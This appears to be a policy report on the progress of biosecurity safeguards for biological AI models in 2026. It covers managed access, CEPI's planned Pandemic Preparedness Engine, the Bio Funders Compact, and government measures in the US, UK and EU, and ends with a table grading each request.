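Managed access has spread fastest among companies that sell general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also launched products for the life sciences, and NTI noted in 2026 that advanced capabilities were becoming concentrated in managed-access programmes for business customers. These companies can afford to check customers,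 and would need accounts and contracts anyway to charge for the service. Their programmes show that vetting is feasible on a commercial scale, but not that a university laboratory could do it.

Honest people sometimes evade controls. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out people in certain regions. The company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm, according to the Congressional Research Service. A host can't assume that someone who evades a check is an attacker, and if many researchers do it, the few dangerous users will be harder to spot.

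### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI, the vaccine funder that helped organise the January 2025 workshop, is planning managed access for an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform would use AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, to speed up vaccine development. It would combine data and tools for everything from tracking pathogens to designing a vaccine and applying for approval.

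Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe access tiers based on how much harm someone could do by misusing a dataset or tool. Users who want the higher-risk capabilities would face stricter checks. CEPI also plans data security measures, guardrails for individual models, and possibly an autonomous AI agent that would monitor the whole system and flag risks. RAND is helping to identify misuse scenarios so that CEPI can prioritize safeguards.

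CEPI's plan draws on all the work since 2024. CEPI wants to base its practices on the protein designers' statement, and RAND brings experience from the Global Risk Index. The link with NTI is even closer because Sarah Carter co-wrote both the NTI framework and the description of CEPI's plan. CEPI's adoption of managed access is therefore a useful trial of the idea but not an independent endorsement.

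CEPI has an advantage over most developers because it needs access controls anyway for human genomes, clinical data, and material covered by licences or international agreements. The users with the fullest access will also sign contracts with CEPI or its partners. Adding a biosecurity check to such a system should cost much less than building a system from scratch.

Fair access may be more difficult. CEPI wants to define clear, objective criteria in advance and wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get what they need, especially during outbreaks. At a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, held with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, participants stressed that decisions about who counts as trusted must account for local context. They also wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee those decisions. NTI's framework has the same tension between consistent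 and flexible criteria. CEPI could ease this tension by letting regional panels decide which institutions meet the published criteria.

None of this is in place yet. Carter and Olsen say that technical development is just beginning, and the CEPI strategy that gives biosecurity a central role runs from 2027 to 2031.

### The Bio Funders Compact

The International Bio Funders Compact, launched in June 2024 with three founding signatories, aims to have projects reviewed before they are funded. According to NTI's slides for the National Academies workshop, funders who join commit to review biosecurity and biosafety before funding a project, check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice, write a plan for doing both, put a person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

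The compact covers all bioscience research, so an AI model gets a review only if the funder applies the process to computational projects. It could still fill the gap the three main documents leave at the planning stage. In 2025, more than 35 experts called on funders to consider biosecurity in their decisions and to work with the compact, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. Signing the compact is only a promise to review projects, so its grade should rise only when funders report completed reviews.

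In its slides, NTI called on government funders, such as the National Science Foundation and NIH, to support platforms that host models under managed access. Two known funding arrangements have narrower purposes. Microsoft's endowment pays IBBIS to look after material from the screening study, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports the biosecurity work on CEPI's platform. Neither would help an academic group that wanted to put its own model behind an API.

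### Government measures in 2026

American policy in 2026 has addressed activities related to biological models but has not regulated the models' developers. The July 2026 policy does not regulate most purely computational research. A November policy on DNA synthesis requires laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties under this policy fall on suppliers and customers, "not necessarily on the developers" of design tools.

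Several Senate bills come closer. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards to make biological datasets ready for use in AI models, which resembles the National Academies' advice on data more than its advice on triggers. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against its unintended use to develop biological and other threats. S. 3741, best known for its rules on DNA orders, would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

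In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's text. Most of what the companies have committed is computing, credits for using their models, technical support and trusted access. The lab is part of a £165 million national initiative, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

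The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. This work would reduce the harm from an engineered pathogen, whichever model someone had used to design it, but would not help a British developer decide whether to publish a model's weights. The lab will have access to models from Basecamp Research, whose co-founder Glen Gowers signed the protein designers' statement, and may get access to Google DeepMind's specialised science models. It would therefore be well placed to evaluate biological models if the government gave it that job.

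In the EU, the AI Office has commissioned biological threat evaluations to help it apply the AI Act. A consortium led by FAR.AI, with SecureBio responsible for the biological part, will monitor how AI might widen access to biological and other weapons, according to SecureBio (2026). The Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI with systemic risk, so they would cover developers of biological models only if a model like ESM3 falls into that category. If it did, the EU would have both a legal duty on the developer of a biological model and an office already paying for tests, a combination the other two lack.

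China gets no grade because the available evidence concerns cooperation between experts rather than government policy. NTI has launched an international working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to improve evaluations of biological capabilities.

### Why so much remains unfinished

None of the main requests has earned a grade of "done". The table adds what seems to be the biggest obstacle to each.

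| Request | Grade | Date and source | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers evaluate their own software | Partly done | October 2025, Shiying. H and ptnhean | No agreed test |
| Protein designers hold regular, secure meetings | Partly done | January 2025, Rosetta Commons | Nobody responsible for calling them |
| The Defense Department and CAISI adopt an if-then strategy | Not graded | May 2026, Miami Herald, on CAISI's tests of general-purpose models | No duty to follow the recommendation |
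| Developers and hosts manage access to riskier biological models | Partly done | November 2024, Google DeepMind's release of the AlphaFold 3 weights | No money for smaller developers, and no duty |
| NTI defines risk tiers and builds a demonstration platform | Promised, with no public evidence found of either | February 2026, Yassif | No agreed test |

One request outside the table has fared much better. The protein designers promised in 2024 to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, and the November policy now requires federally funded American laboratories to do the same. Unlike the other requests, this one is backed by a common industry screening method, the leverage of federal grants, a binding policy, and an agency, NIST, in charge of the standards.

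The lack of a test is probably the most serious problem, because the other remedies depend on having one. If a law required developers to evaluate their models today, they would have to choose the method themselves, and many might answer much as authors do on a conference checklist. Funders would not know what to pay for either. Carter and Olsen report that CEPI found no ready-made solutions or established best practices for biological AI tools, even though it could consult experts from around the world. The projects by RAND, the EU's contractors and the new working group may eventually supply a test, although the EU's work mainly concerns what AI in general lets people do.

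Money is a simpler problem. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports continued disruption from changes in US federal funding, so American academics who can't afford to host a model and check its users can't count on the government to pay for it soon. But AI BioDesign and the UK's lab show that there is plenty of money for AI in biology. A small share of a large grant could pay for evaluation and hosting if the funder required it.

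If oversight is voluntary, only careful developers take on the burden. Manlangit and colleagues observe that a researcher can open a leading protein engineering model in a web browser, and that its output may not trigger any licensing or reporting requirement. The experts who signed the 2025 statement wanted governments to promote safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives as best practices develop. Waiting for best practices makes sense for detailed rules about evaluation. There is less reason to delay a simple requirement that developers tell an agency what a new model can do and how they plan to release it, because they can report that without an agreed test.

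Under such a duty, someone would have to receive the reports, and nobody has that job now. In the US, CAISI tests general-purpose models, NIST is writing the standards for DNA suppliers, and the White House science office is supposed to bring agencies together to monitor AI in biology. NTI and IBBIS are private organisations that can advise developers or look after their material but can't require anything of them. CAISI looks like the natural choice, since it already evaluates models and once asked biological developers about their practices. But the government would have to extend CAISI's work to models that are far smaller than a chatbot and often come from universities, and CAISI has no testing agreements with universities like those it has signed with the large companies.
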